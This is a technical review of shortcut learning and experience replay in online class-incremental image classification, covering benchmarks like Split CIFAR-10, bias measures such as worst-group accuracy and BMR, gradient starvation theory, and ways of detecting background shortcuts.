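# Shortcut Learning and Replay in Online Class-Incremental Learning

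## What are online class-incremental learning, replay and shortcuts?

Online class-incremental learning is a machine learning setting in which a model, usually an image classifier, learns new classes a few at a time from a stream of examples that passes only once. It is a branch of continual learning, the study of models that keep learning while their data changes. When neural networks train on new material, they quickly lose much of what they could do before, a failure called catastrophic forgetting. The most common defence is replay, which means storing a small number of old examples and training on them again alongside the new ones.

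Besides forgetting, a network may also learn shortcuts. For example, a network trained to separate airplanes from cats may learn to separate sky from grass instead, because that is easier and gives the same answers on the photographs it has seen. This shortcut fails once birds are introduced, because they also appear against the sky. Replay, the usual defence against forgetting, may preserve the shortcut because it stores whole photographs, including the sky.

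### The stream, the tasks and the shared classifier

Wei, Ye and colleagues (2023) describe the usual setting in *Online Prototype Learning for Online Continual Learning*. The stream is a sequence of datasets $D_1, \dots, D_T$, one for each task, and no two tasks share a class. The model receives a small batch of labelled images at a time and cannot revisit an image after its batch has passed unless the image was saved in memory. At test time, one classifier must choose among all the classes seen so far without being told which task an image came from. *Memory-efficient Continual Learning with Prototypical Exemplar Condensation* (2026) still uses this setting, with a single pass, no task identity and a small memory.

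Split CIFAR-10 is a standard benchmark. CIFAR-10 contains 32×32-pixel photographs in ten classes, and the split version divides them into five successive tasks of two classes. Each task has 10,000 training images and 2,000 test images. With batches of ten images, a task lasts 1,000 steps and the whole stream lasts 5,000.

Online class-incremental learning is easy to confuse with three neighbouring settings, which provide much of the evidence on spurious correlations. *Three types of incremental learning* (van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias, 2022) sets out the distinctions that most of the field now uses. In task-incremental learning, the model is told at test time which task an image belongs to, so a network that learned cats and dogs first, and cows and horses later, never has to tell a cat from a cow. In domain-incremental learning, the possible answers stay the same but the conditions change,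 as when a model must recognise the same objects first indoors and then outdoors. In many-epoch training, also called offline or batch training, the model can go over each task's images any number of times before the next task begins.

The single pass lowers accuracy even without forgetting. In *Online Class-Incremental Continual Learning with Adversarial Shapley Value*, Shim, Mai and colleagues (2021) trained a network on all of CIFAR-10 in shuffled order, so that every class was present throughout. The network reached 62.9% accuracy after one pass and 79.7% after five.

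Each image arrives in the stream only "once", but many methods take several training steps on a batch before moving to the next. Soutif–Cormerais, Carta and colleagues, in *A Comprehensive Empirical Evaluation on Online Continual Learning*, describe this as usual practice. They took three steps per batch on one benchmark and nine on another, drawing a new sample from the memory at each step.

### One step of experience replay

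Experience replay (ER) is the basic replay method, and most others are variations on it. One example setup is the Split CIFAR-10 stream with a memory of 500 images and Wei and colleagues' batch sizes.

Ten new images arrive, all from the two classes of the current task. The learner draws 64 images at random from the memory, which may come from any class so far. It joins the two batches, computes the classification error on all 74 images and adjusts the network's weights once to reduce it. In symbols, the quantity that the step reduces is

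$$L = L_{\text{new}} + \lambda L_{\text{memory}},$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much the stored images count. Last, the learner decides which of the ten new images to keep, and the next batch arrives.

Basic ER makes that last decision by reservoir sampling, a rule that *Online Continual Learning via Logit Adjusted Softmax* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2023) credits to a 1985 paper by Jeffrey Vitter. The learner stores every image until the memory is full. After that, when the $n$-th image of the stream arrives, the learner draws a random whole number from 1 to $n$. If the number is no larger than the memory size $M$, the new image replaces the one in the slot with that number; otherwise the learner discards the new image. The new image therefore enters the memory with probability $M/n$. An older image was in the memory with probability $M/(n-1)$ before this draw and survives it with probability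 $(n-1)/n$, so its probability of being in the memory afterwards is also $M/n$. This means that every image seen so far is always equally likely to be in the memory, and the rule works without the length of the stream being known in advance.

In the example, that chance is one in twenty at the end of the first task, when the memory holds about 250 images of each of the two classes. By the end of the stream, it is one in a hundred, and the memory holds about 50 images of each of the ten classes. With 64 draws per step and 1,000 steps per task, each memory slot supplies a training image about 128 times during a single task, while an image that never enters the memory is used in only one step. Reservoir sampling selects images regardless of what they show, so the mix of backgrounds in the memory follows the mix in the stream.

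Other replay methods change which images the learner stores in memory, which ones it retrieves, or how it uses them. Plain ER remains hard to beat. When Soutif–Cormerais and colleagues tuned nine methods with equal care, most of the specialised ones performed similarly to it.

### Shortcuts, with a running example

A spurious correlation is a link between an image attribute and a class that holds in the training data, even though the attribute does not define the class. A shortcut is a decision rule that relies on such a link, or on a cue too narrow to hold beyond the training data. A dataset can contain a spurious correlation that a given model does not use.

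The example that Wei and colleagues give will serve throughout. In the first task the classes are airplane and cat, and the airplanes are in the sky while the cats are on grass. In the second task the classes are bird and deer, again with sky and grass behind them. (The pairing is for illustration. In the Split CIFAR-10 runs that they show, airplanes arrive together with automobiles, and birds with cats.)

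If every photograph follows the pattern, a model that looks only at the background gets everything right on the first task. It could also get everything right on the second if it were told at test time that the choice was between bird and deer. With one classifier over all four classes and no such hint, the sky only narrows the answer to airplane or bird, so the model can score at most 50%. The background is here a local spurious feature, which separates the classes within a task but not across all tasks together. The first task could not have revealed the problem, because the background predicted the class without exception in that task.

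In real photographs, the background seldom matches the class perfectly. Suppose that 95% of the airplanes are in the sky and 5% are parked on a grass airfield, and that 95% of the cats are on grass and 5% are on a rooftop with sky behind them. The airplanes in the sky and the cats on grass are bias-aligned examples, which follow the spurious correlation, while the parked airplanes and the rooftop cats are bias-conflicting examples, which break it. Bias-conflicting examples are valuable in training because they are the only pictures on which the background rule gives the wrong answer.

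Shortcuts are not always backgrounds. Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Shortcut Debiasing for Online Continual Learning*, point to the legs of a dog, which are enough to tell dogs from birds and useless once other four-legged animals appear. Their formal definition rests on this kind of failure. A feature $f_s$ of the network, meaning a number that the network computes from an image, is a shortcut if it responds strongly on average both to the images seen so far and to images from a distribution not yet seen:

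$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[|f_s(x)|\big] \ge \rho \quad \text{and} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\tilde{x}}\big[|f_s(\tilde{x})|\big] \ge \epsilon,$$

with $x$ drawn from the seen data, $\tilde{x}$ from the unseen data, and $\rho$ and $\epsilon$ as thresholds. This captures what goes wrong in a class-incremental stream, but it casts a wide net. A feature that responds to wings would count as a shortcut for airplanes as soon as birds turned up, although wings belong to both and a good classifier would want to keep that feature and combine it with others.

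### Accuracy and forgetting

Write $a_{i,j}$ for the accuracy on the test images of task $j$ after the model has trained on tasks 1 to $i$. Shim and colleagues, like Wei and colleagues, define average accuracy at the end of the stream:

$$A_T = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T} a_{T,j}.$$

Forgetting compares the final accuracy on each earlier task with the best accuracy the model ever had on it:

$$F_T = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{j=1}^{T-1}\Big(\max_{l<T} a_{l,j} - a_{T,j}\Big).$$

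Suppose the model scores 96% on airplane and cat after the first task. After the second task, it scores 30% on airplane and cat and 90% on bird and deer. Its average accuracy is then 60%, and its forgetting is 66 percentage points.

Forgetting scores can be hard to interpret in this setting. Soutif–Cormerais and colleagues note that part of the drop in accuracy on earlier tasks comes from the problem getting harder rather than from lost knowledge. In Split CIFAR-10, the model first chooses between two classes, then among four, and by the end among ten. Wei and colleagues add that a method which never learned a task well has little to forget, so a low forgetting score can mean that the method learned poorly.

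"Average accuracy" itself has two meanings in this literature. Kim and colleagues take the accuracy at the end of every task, not only the last, and average those:

$$A_{\text{avg}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} A_i.$$

In the two-task example, this gives (96 + 60)/2, or 78%, for the same model that scored 60% under the first formula. The second formula usually gives higher scores because it includes the early stages, when there are few classes to choose from. On Split CIFAR-10, Kim and colleagues report 55.4% for plain ER, while Wei and colleagues report 26.0% and Shim and colleagues 32.2%, both with 500 stored images. The whole gap can't be attributed to the formula, because training details also differ between papers. Soutif–Cormerais and colleagues provide a cleaner comparison, since they scored ER both ways in one set of experiments on the 100-class version of the benchmark. ER reached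 28.2% at the end of the stream and 36.6% as an average over the whole stream (for the average, they measured accuracy after every batch, on held-out validation images). Scores from different papers are comparable only if both the formula and the set-up match.

Recency bias, which is separate from shortcuts, can also lower scores on old tasks. It is the output layer's tendency to favour the classes seen last, which Huang and colleagues attribute to those classes' excess share of recent training batches. In their ten-task test, ER assigned about 38% of the test images to the newest task's classes, when the correct share was 10%. A shortcut is a faulty cue that the model relies on, and it can remain even when the model predicts every class in the right proportion.

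### Measures of bias

Accuracy on ordinary test images can hide a shortcut almost completely, because most of those images follow the same correlation as the training data. Take the first task with its 5% of exceptions, and suppose a model has these accuracies:

| | Sky behind | Grass behind |
|---|---|---|
| Airplane | 98% | 40% |
| Cat | 50% | 97% |

On test images with the same 95-to-5 mix, its overall accuracy is just under 95%. The measures of bias are either the accuracy in each cell or the change in predictions when the background changes.

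Worst-group accuracy is the lowest figure in such a table. If $A(h, D^{a,y})$ is the accuracy of model $h$ on test images with attribute $a$ and class $y$, then

$$\text{WGA}(h) = \min_{a,\,y} A(h, D^{a,y}),$$

which is 40% here, for airplanes on grass. It says how badly the model can fail, but a group may also score low because its images are hard for some other reason.

A more direct test keeps the object and changes only the attribute. Lee, Jung and Moon (2024), in *Continual Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, define the bias-flipped misclassification rate (BMR) this way. For each test image $x_i$ with class $y_i$ they make a counterfactual twin $x_i^*$, identical except for the spurious attribute, and count how often a correct answer turns wrong:

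$$\text{BMR}(h) = \frac{\big|\{i : h(x_i) = y_i \text{ and } h(x_i^*) \ne y_i\}\big|}{\big|\{i : h(x_i) = y_i\}\big|}.$$

If a model classifies 80 images correctly but misclassifies 20 of them when the sky is replaced with grass, its BMR is 25%. Lee and colleagues used attributes that a computer can switch, such as whether an image is in colour or greyscale, or whether it is clean or noisy.

In class-incremental learning, BMR can be undefined, because it counts only images that the model first gets right, and a model that has entirely forgotten a task gets none right. Lee and colleagues saw this with plain fine-tuning, which trains on each new task with no protection against forgetting. After the second task, the model assigned every image of the first task to one of the new classes. They plotted the undefined rate as 0%, which readers could mistake for an absence of bias.

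Some attributes resist editing. There is no simple way to produce the same face with a different gender, and for such data Lee and colleagues fall back on the difference of classwise accuracy (DCA). For each class it takes the largest accuracy gap between any two values of the attribute, and then averages over the set of classes $Y$:

$$\text{DCA}(h) = \frac{1}{|Y|}\sum_{y \in Y}\max_{a,\,a'}\big|A(h, D^{a,y}) - A(h, D^{a',y})\big|.$$

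In the table above, the gaps are 58 points for airplanes and 47 for cats, so the DCA is 52.5. Computing the DCA requires only labels for the attribute, not edited images. However, it compares different photographs. A parked airplane differs from a flying one in angle and distance as well as background, and the DCA cannot separate those effects from the effect of the grass.

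## Why does a single pass over a stream favour shortcuts?

Networks trained by gradient descent tend to learn the simplest useful feature first, even when data are plentiful. An online class-incremental stream should make this worse. Each task has so few classes that a crude feature can separate them, and the network sees each image only once, so features that take longer to learn get few updates. There is strong evidence that networks favour simple features, but much less evidence that a single pass makes this worse.

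### Simple features come first

Researchers call this tendency simplicity bias. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) describes an extreme case, using artificial datasets in which one feature was simpler to use than the others. Scrambling that feature reduced trained networks to guessing, but they still separated the classes perfectly when all the complex features were scrambled at once. The result was the same for fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks, and adding further complex features did not change it.

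A theorem in *Robust Learning with Progressive Data Expansion Against Spurious Correlation* (2023) covers the early steps of training a two-layer convolutional network. The network learns the spurious feature rapidly, while its learning of the core feature, which defines the class, hardly moves from its starting value. Accuracy then equals the share of images that follow the correlation. If 5% of the airplane and cat images were exceptions, accuracy would be 95%.

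The order of learning would matter little if the network always went on to learn the slower feature. Often it does not, because of the loss function. Give airplanes the label $y=+1$ and cats $y=-1$, and let $f(x)$ be the network's score for image $x$. The margin $\gamma = y f(x)$ is positive when the network is right and large when it is also confident. The cross-entropy loss and its gradient with respect to the weights $\theta$ are

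$$\ell = \log(1+e^{-\gamma}), \qquad \nabla_\theta \ell = -\sigma(-\gamma)\, y\, \nabla_\theta f(x), \qquad \sigma(u)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}.$$

The factor $\sigma(-\gamma)$ scales the weight update from an image. It is 0.5 at a margin of 0, 0.12 at a margin of 2 and 0.018 at a margin of 4, and it applies to every feature in the image. Once the sky alone gives an airplane a margin of 4, the update from the wings in that photograph is less than 4% of what it would have been at a margin of 0.

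The exceptions push the other way. A parked airplane has a negative margin under the background rule, so its factor is close to 1. Suppose that only the background drives the score, with margin $m$ on ordinary images and $-m$ on exceptions, and that exceptions make up a share $\lambda$ of the data. The background feature stops growing when the two pushes cancel:

$$(1-\lambda)\,\sigma(-m) = \lambda\,\sigma(m), \qquad \text{so} \qquad m = \log\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}.$$

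When 5% of the images are exceptions, this happens at a margin of about 2.9. A feature that is right on every image, such as the shape of the airplane, then gets an average push of $2\lambda(1-\lambda) = 0.095$, compared with 0.5 at the start. Half of this push comes from the exceptions. With 1% exceptions the push falls to 0.02, and with none it shrinks towards zero.

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the name gradient starvation for this effect, in a setting where a frequent feature slows the learning of a rarer one. Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, gave it a formal definition. If $s_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ in the training data and $z_j^*$ is the network's response to feature $j$ at the end of training, then feature $i$ starves feature $j$ when

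$$\frac{\mathrm{d} z_j^*}{\mathrm{d}(s_i^2)} < 0.$$

When two coupled features differ in strength, making one stronger leaves the trained network less responsive to the other. This has been proved for two classes in a linearised network, an approximation in which the output is a linear function of the weights.

More training need not help, because the definition concerns the end of training. In a toy example with points on a plane, Pezeshki and colleagues shifted two classes slightly so that a straight line could just separate them. A network with 500 hidden units then used only the horizontal position. Training for longer did not change this, and neither did dropout, weight decay or another optimiser. They also discuss a thought experiment about a chess book in which red arrows mark the best moves. A network can get every position in the book right by following the arrows. Learning about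 the arrows does no harm in itself, but training then no longer pushes the network to learn chess.

Their experiments on images are mixed evidence for starvation. They trained a standard network for 1,000 epochs (complete passes over the data) on handwritten digits whose colour was linked to the label. It scored 23.7% on test images with the link reversed, against 73.0% for a network trained and tested in greyscale. But a quarter of the labels in that dataset are deliberately wrong, so the digit's shape predicts the label at most 75% of the time, while colour predicts it 80% to 90% of the time. Even a network that used both features well would therefore have relied on colour. Their test on celebrity photographs is more convincing, because the network had to recognise hair colour, which is plainly visible. Blond men made up 0.85% of the training images, and the network reached 94.6% accuracy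 on average but 40.4% in the worst group.

### A proof for one-pass training

In June 2026, LaBonte and Muthukumar proved in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* that a network trained on each example only once can favour a shortcut, and they did so without linearising the network. SGD is stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method.

Each input is a list of $d$ numbers, all +1 or −1. The class is +1 if the first two numbers differ and −1 if they match, a rule known as exclusive-or (XOR). Neither number alone carries any information about the class, so the network has to combine them. The third number is the shortcut, which equals the class label in a fraction $1-\lambda$ of the examples. The remaining numbers are noise.

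Earlier work showed that a two-layer network can learn XOR in one pass from roughly $d$ examples, up to logarithmic factors, when there is no shortcut. LaBonte and Muthukumar proved that when there is a shortcut, the network trained on a comparable number of examples is almost always right on examples that follow the shortcut and almost always wrong on those that break it.

The shortcut dominates because it starts with a larger boost. After a very short initial phase, it begins to grow exponentially. The XOR feature can grow at a similar rate, but its initial boost is smaller by a factor of about $\sqrt{d}$. By the time it might catch up, the shortcut has produced large margins on most examples, so the factor $\sigma(-\gamma)$ has become very small and the XOR feature almost stops growing.

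The theorem requires small initial weights, batches larger than $d$ and, most restrictively, exceptions that become vanishingly rare, with $\lambda$ shrinking faster than $1/\log d$ as $d$ grows. When the share of exceptions stays fixed, the network may recover. In simulations with $d=100$ and enough exceptions, several neurons picked up the XOR feature around step 500. The shortcut did not disappear, and separate groups of neurons carried the two features. LaBonte and Muthukumar also analysed an idealised single neuron, in which the XOR feature grows at the rate

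$$R(\lambda) = 2\lambda(1-\lambda)\log\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}$$

once the shortcut has levelled off. This is 0.28 with 5% of exceptions and 0.09 with 1%, so catching up takes about three times as long in the second case.

Those 500 steps of recovery also used 2.5 million fresh examples, in batches of 5,000, while the whole Split CIFAR-10 stream has 50,000 images. The two problems are too different to compare directly, but a network that would eventually learn the better feature may well run out of data first.

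### Few classes make a weak cue sufficient

A model needs only one yes-or-no feature to separate two classes. In the first task, calling every sky picture an airplane and every grass picture a cat gives 95% accuracy. If the second task has the same 95-to-5 mix, with sky behind 95% of the birds and 5% of the deer, then calling every sky picture a bird and every grass picture a deer also gives 95%.

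Over all four classes, a rule based on background alone still has only two answers to give, one for sky and one for grass. If it answers airplane and cat, it gets 95% of the airplanes and cats right and every bird and deer wrong. With classes of equal size, its accuracy is

$$\frac{0.95+0.95+0+0}{4} = 47.5\%,$$

and no other pair of answers does better. Over the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a rule with two answers could never exceed 20%, however neatly the background divided the classes.

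The number of classes also affects the training signal. In the two-class task, a network that has learned only the background can give an airplane in the sky a 95% probability of being an airplane. The gradient on the correct class's score has a size of one minus that probability, or 0.05. If the network trained on all four classes together, the sky would fit airplane and bird equally well, so each would get 47.5%, and the gradient would be 0.525, more than ten times as large. Training on two classes at a time therefore gives the network a much weaker signal to find a better feature than training on all four at once.

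Lesort (2022), in *Continual Feature Selection*, gives local spurious features, such as the sky here, a formal definition. Let $c(D,z,y)$ be the correlation between feature $z$ and class $y$ in dataset $D$. The feature is discriminative for $y$ if this correlation is much higher than the one for any other class in $D$. A local spurious feature passes that test on its own task $\mathcal{T}_t$, with classes $\mathcal{Y}_t$, and fails it on the full sequence $\mathcal{C}_T$, with classes $\mathcal{Y}$:

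$$\forall y' \in \mathcal{Y}_t \setminus \{y\}:\; c(\mathcal{T}_t,z,y) \gg c(\mathcal{T}_t,z,y'), \quad \text{but} \quad \exists y'' \in \mathcal{Y} \setminus \{y\}:\; c(\mathcal{C}_T,z,y) \not\gg c(\mathcal{C}_T,z,y'').$$

(Lesort's printed formula lacks the negation in the second half, but the accompanying text makes the meaning clear.)

| Feature | Separates classes within the task | Separates classes over all tasks | Separates classes in the test images |
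|---|---|---|---|
| Good | yes | yes | yes |
| Spurious | yes | yes | no |
| Local spurious | yes | no | no |

An ordinary spurious feature fails because the test images differ from the training images. If all the cars in the training set are red and all the bikes are white, colour separates the two classes until a white car appears in the test set. A local spurious feature fails even when the training and test images match, because the learner had not yet seen the other classes when it learned the feature.

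Lesort's SpuriousCIFAR2 experiments deal with ordinary spurious features. Lesort divided CIFAR-10 into two classes, transport (including horses) and everything else, and added a coloured square of 2×2 pixels at a random place in the training images. The square's colour indicated the class. Each of the ten tasks used new colours, and the final test images had no squares. Every task had the same two classes, so the setting was domain-incremental rather than class-incremental, and it was not online because the models trained for many epochs.

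When every training image had a square, a model trained on one task was nearly perfect on images with squares and close to guessing on images without them. Over the ten tasks, models sometimes found a good solution and then lost it. The methods' average accuracies stayed below 70%, while a model trained without any squares reached 96.7%. Replay with 100 stored images per class did worse than three methods designed for spurious correlations, including Pezeshki and colleagues' remedy for gradient starvation. However, when at least a quarter of the images had no square, replay and even plain fine-tuning did best. These images are milder exceptions than a parked airplane because they lack the cue but don't contradict it.

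Lesort ran a separate test of local spurious features on four datasets, each split into five tasks with different classes. A frozen, pretrained network supplied the features, and a linear classifier learned a separate set of outputs for each task without replay. Lesort froze each set of outputs after its task, which made forgetting impossible. Accuracy was still much lower when the classifier chose among all the classes than when it chose among the classes of a single task.

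Choosing among more classes is harder in any case, so Lesort compared the drop with that of a classifier that picks the class with the nearest average features. This classifier does no feature selection, and its accuracy fell much less. Making the outputs' weights equal in size did not close the gap. Lesort concludes that the linear classifier had selected features that worked only locally. This argument works by elimination and does not identify the features. The outputs for one task had also never been trained against images from another, so their scores might not be comparable even with equal-sized weights. Forgetting did not cause the loss, though, and it occurred even with pretrained features.

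Lesort considers replay an excellent solution to this problem because it trains the model on old and new classes together. Its success must depend on how well a few stored images represent the old classes.

### Few updates for slower features

In the first task of the running example, 500 of the 10,000 images are exceptions. In one pass, each exception arrives once, in a batch of ten images, and about 60% of the batches contain no exceptions. Over fifty epochs, the model would train on exceptions 25,000 times instead of 500. Replay also repeats exceptions, but only those in the memory. If the memory holds 500 images, about 25 of them are exceptions at the end of the task.

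Besides adding training steps, repeating examples can help a network find features that a short single pass would miss. *The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks* (2024) compares training on fresh examples with training repeatedly on the same ones, for problems where the answer depends on a few directions in the input. On some of these problems, the one-pass network found only the first direction, while the network that reused its examples also found others. Two steps on the same batch are enough for a large class of problems, though neither approach works for some targets. The theory doesn't involve spurious features, so it supports only the general point about repetition.

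*A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* (2022) provides the most direct measurements of how a network's reliance on an easy cue changes during training. The networks sorted CIFAR-100 images into two classes, with 80% of the images inverted in one class and 20% in the other. Bias amplification means that the predictions follow the inversion more closely than the training labels do. Over 500 epochs, it was strongest early on, declined as accuracy improved, and rose slightly near the end. Accuracy on the images that broke the pattern began very low and climbed slowly.

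The experimenters then swapped the roles, so that the network had to recognise inversion and the object in the picture was the misleading cue. Early training now dampened the bias. Stopping early therefore favours whatever is easiest to recognise, which is a problem only when the shortcut is easier to recognise than the class. When it is, the pattern is regular enough for the method in *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias* (2023) to pick out exceptions to the shortcut from the network's behaviour in the first few epochs.

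Longer training does not reliably prevent shortcuts, though. In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020), large networks trained to zero training error used the spurious feature and memorised the exceptions, even when rare groups had extra weight in the loss. Smaller models, which could not memorise the exceptions, had much better worst-group accuracy but lower average accuracy. A network that sees the same photograph of a parked airplane fifty times may memorise it.

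*An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification* (2024) also suggests that short training is not the danger. In its simplified regression model, brief training adds almost no bias. Longer training then amplifies bias in models with more parameters than examples and reduces it in smaller ones. The paper compares the gap in error between two groups under a shared model with the gap under separate models. The CIFAR-100 experiment measures a different quantity, so both results can be true.

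Another possibility is that the network learns the better features early but its output layer makes little use of them. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022) tests this by retraining only the last layer of a network. After retraining, worst-group accuracy was close to its best by the fifth epoch and stayed roughly level from then on, even where further training harmed the original network. If the same holds in a stream, the missing epochs may matter less than the argument from few updates suggests. However, this result came after five passes over a fixed dataset, and an online learner gets only one.

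### What a shortcut does to other tasks

Kim and colleagues, whose method DropTop suppresses the features to which a network responds most strongly, argue that shortcuts damage both later and earlier tasks. Their argument contrasts shortcuts, which by their definition respond strongly to both seen and unseen data, with non-shortcut features. A non-shortcut feature $f_n$ responds strongly only to the seen data:

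$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[|f_n(x)|\big] \ge \rho \quad \text{and} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\tilde{x}}\big[|f_n(\tilde{x})|\big] < \epsilon.$$

Neither definition mentions the classes, so together they count useful shared parts such as wings or legs as shortcuts, and some bad cues as non-shortcuts. If airport tarmac appears behind airplanes and never again in the stream, a tarmac detector counts as a non-shortcut, although a good classifier should not rely on such a background cue. Lesort's definition at least depends on whether a feature separates classes, but it avoids this problem only in part, since tarmac would fail as an ordinary spurious feature if the test airplanes were elsewhere.

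Kim and colleagues call their first property low transferability. They argue that if a shortcut from the current task also appears in the next one, it no longer discriminates, so the model must learn a new feature from a poor starting point and converges more slowly. This holds only partly in the running example. A model cannot use the sky to tell a bird from an airplane, but the sky separates birds from deer as well as it separated airplanes from cats, so a network that already detects sky might learn the second task faster. The proof gives no bound on convergence speed that would show which effect is larger.

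The second property, high forgetability, fits the example better. A network's score for each class is a sum of contributions from its features. When the network learns in the second task to associate sky with birds, the sky feature adds to the bird score for every image with sky in it, including the old airplanes. Kim and colleagues assume that shortcut features have larger activations than other features, and conclude that this wrong contribution will often decide the prediction. The mechanism is plausible, but other features may outweigh the sky feature even if its activation is large, and replaying old airplanes counteracts the change in weights.

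They tested both properties with experience replay on handwritten digits, first 0 against 1 and then 2 against 3. With coloured digits, accuracy on the second task rose more slowly and accuracy on the first fell faster than with ordinary digits. Both results match the predictions, but the explanations are hard to reconcile. They attribute the slow learning to the red and green features from the first task not applying to the second, yet they attribute the forgetting to red or green becoming a cue again, this time for 2 or 3.

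### One epoch against many

Kim and colleagues also compared online with standard training, using ImageNet photographs from nine broad classes. One version of the images showed only the background and the other only the object. In an online stream of four two-class tasks, experience replay averaged 31.9% with backgrounds and 34.4% with objects, which they report as a relative difference of 7.6%. In standard training the figures were 28.4% and 29.1%, with a reported relative difference of 2.7%. They take this as a sign that background shortcuts do more harm online.

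The comparison is only weak evidence that a single pass favours shortcuts. After the first task, dogs against birds, both online networks scored about 54%, when guessing would give 50%, so neither had learned much. A network trained on pictures without objects also has to use the background, so its score doesn't show how strongly it would rely on the background if an object were there. The standard run differed from the online one in the number of passes, but also in not splitting the classes into tasks. The gap between the online networks did widen as classes accumulated, to 16.3% against 21.2% after the last task, but that fits the argument about few classes per task at least as well as the argument about seeing each image once.

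Shah, Gonzalez and colleagues (2025) varied the number of epochs on the same biased stream in *Confounder-Free Continual Learning via Recursive Feature Normalization*. Their stream had five stages of synthetic images, with the same two classes throughout and a spurious attribute whose value was known for every image. With few epochs, only their method removed the attribute's influence from the network's features. Two competing methods needed to see the same examples repeatedly. This is evidence about how quickly remedies work, but they draw no conclusion about whether an ordinary network becomes more biased with fewer passes. In their main experiments, 100 epochs per stage did not remove the ordinary network's bias, and its accuracy still differed from that of an unbiased classifier by 18 to 28 percentage points.

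No published study appears to have compared one epoch of training with many for an ordinary replay learner on the same biased class-incremental stream. The claim that online training makes shortcuts worse is therefore supported only by argument so far.

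## How can we tell that a model relies on shortcuts?

To test whether online learning makes shortcuts worse, researchers need to know which cues a trained network uses, and ordinary test accuracy does not reveal them. They can draw heatmaps, remove a cue from the test images, swap it for another while keeping the rest of the image the same, or look for training images whose loss stays high. Finding a shortcut does not prove that it causes forgetting, because a network's output layer can fail while the features beneath it stay useful.

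### Heatmaps

Heatmap methods mark the parts of an image that contributed most to a prediction. Grad-CAM++, a common one, takes the feature maps of a late convolutional layer, where each value corresponds to a region of the image. It uses gradients to estimate how strongly each map affects the score of the predicted class, uses these estimates as weights to sum the maps, and overlays the result on the image.

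Wei and colleagues applied Grad-CAM++ to networks trained on Split CIFAR-10 with 200 stored images. With plain experience replay (ER), the heatmaps of an airplane from the first task and a bird from the second both highlighted the sky. With their own method, OnPro, the heatmaps highlighted the airplane and the bird. Wei and colleagues infer that ER forgets almost everything about the old classes because it relies on shortcuts.

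A few selected pictures can't show how common the pattern is, and these come from the training set. ER also classified all of them correctly, so none is an example of an airplane being forgotten.

Wei and colleagues also found that, after training on birds and cats, ER lost more accuracy on airplanes than on automobiles, the other class in the first task. They say this is "probably" because airplanes and birds have similar backgrounds. But airplanes and birds also have wings and a similar outline, so a network that used only the objects' features could show the same loss.

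Kim and colleagues tracked activation maps during training on ImageNet photographs. ER relied increasingly on the grass around a dog, and on part of a leopard's face rather than the whole animal. These are again single examples.

Even a large sample of heatmaps could mislead. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted artefacts in images and trained networks that demonstrably relied on them. They tested whether three kinds of explanation, including heatmaps, would reveal the artefact to someone who did not know what to look for. None did so reliably, and they did worst on artefacts that are hard to see, such as a blurred background. Heatmap methods also sometimes pointed to an artefact that the network did not use. So when a heatmap highlights the sky, researchers still need to change the sky and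 test whether the network relies on it.

### Removing the cue from the test images

Kim and colleagues ran such a test on Split ImageNet-9, their stream of four two-class ImageNet tasks. They trained networks on the original photographs with a memory of 500 images, then tested them on unedited photographs and on two edited versions. One version keeps only the object. The other uses style transfer to replace the textures while preserving the shapes. The table gives the accuracy after each task, averaged over the four tasks, for ER and four other replay methods without any treatment for shortcuts.

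| Method | How it differs from ER | Original | Object only | Repainted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ER | – | 46.1% | 32.8% | 39.3% |
| DER++ | also trains on saved outputs | 44.2% | 33.2% | 37.8% |
| MIR | replays images that a trial update harms most | 39.3% | 32.1% | 34.0% |
| GSS | stores images with diverse gradients | 40.3% | 34.5% | 35.3% |
| ASER | picks images by their value for class boundaries | 39.7% | 30.2% | 33.6% |

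Guessing would average 26% accuracy, because there are two classes to choose from after the first task, four after the second, and so on. ER was 20 points better than guessing on the original photographs, but only 7 points better on isolated objects and 13 on repainted pictures. It also beat GSS by 5.8 points when the backgrounds were present, but trailed it by 1.7 points when they were removed.

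Part of the drop in accuracy may have nothing to do with shortcuts. The networks were not trained on objects cut out along their edges or photographs repainted in another style. Such pictures can produce unusual values in every layer and cause errors even in a network that has learned to recognise the objects. A fairer test would paste each object onto a background from another photograph of its own class and onto one from a different class. Both versions would look equally artificial, so any difference in accuracy would come from the link between background and class.

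When Kim and colleagues trained ER on isolated objects, it averaged 34.4%, hardly better than the 32.8% in the table, even though it had become familiar with such pictures. This comparison gives only a rough idea of how much the odd look matters, because their run used a smaller memory and a lower learning rate. Still, it suggests that ER learns little from objects alone in a single pass, whether or not they look familiar.

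The isolated objects contain enough information to be recognised. Kim and colleagues also tested L2P and DualPrompt, two methods that adapt a large pretrained network by learning small additional inputs called prompts. Their accuracy fell from about 95% on the original photographs to 91% on isolated objects and to between 86% and 88% on repainted ones. Pretraining on a huge collection of images probably made these networks both more tolerant of odd-looking pictures and less dependent on backgrounds.

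### Switching a known attribute

The bias-flipped misclassification rate (BMR) gives more direct evidence that an attribute caused the model to change its answer, if the edit changed nothing else. The change is also less likely to be due to the edited image looking unfamiliar when both values of the attribute occur in training, as colour and greyscale images can.

A BMR still needs a baseline, because a network that is unsure about an image may change its answer after any small edit. An online learner that misclassifies half of its test images is probably unsure about many of the rest. Researchers could compare the BMR with how often a harmless edit, such as a slight shift of the image, changes the answer.

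Worst-group accuracy and other group measures need a test set with enough exceptions to the shortcut. Split CIFAR-10 has 1,000 test images per class. If 5% of the airplanes are parked on grass, that group contains only 50 images. A measured accuracy of 40% on those images has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so the true figure could easily be 30% or 50%.

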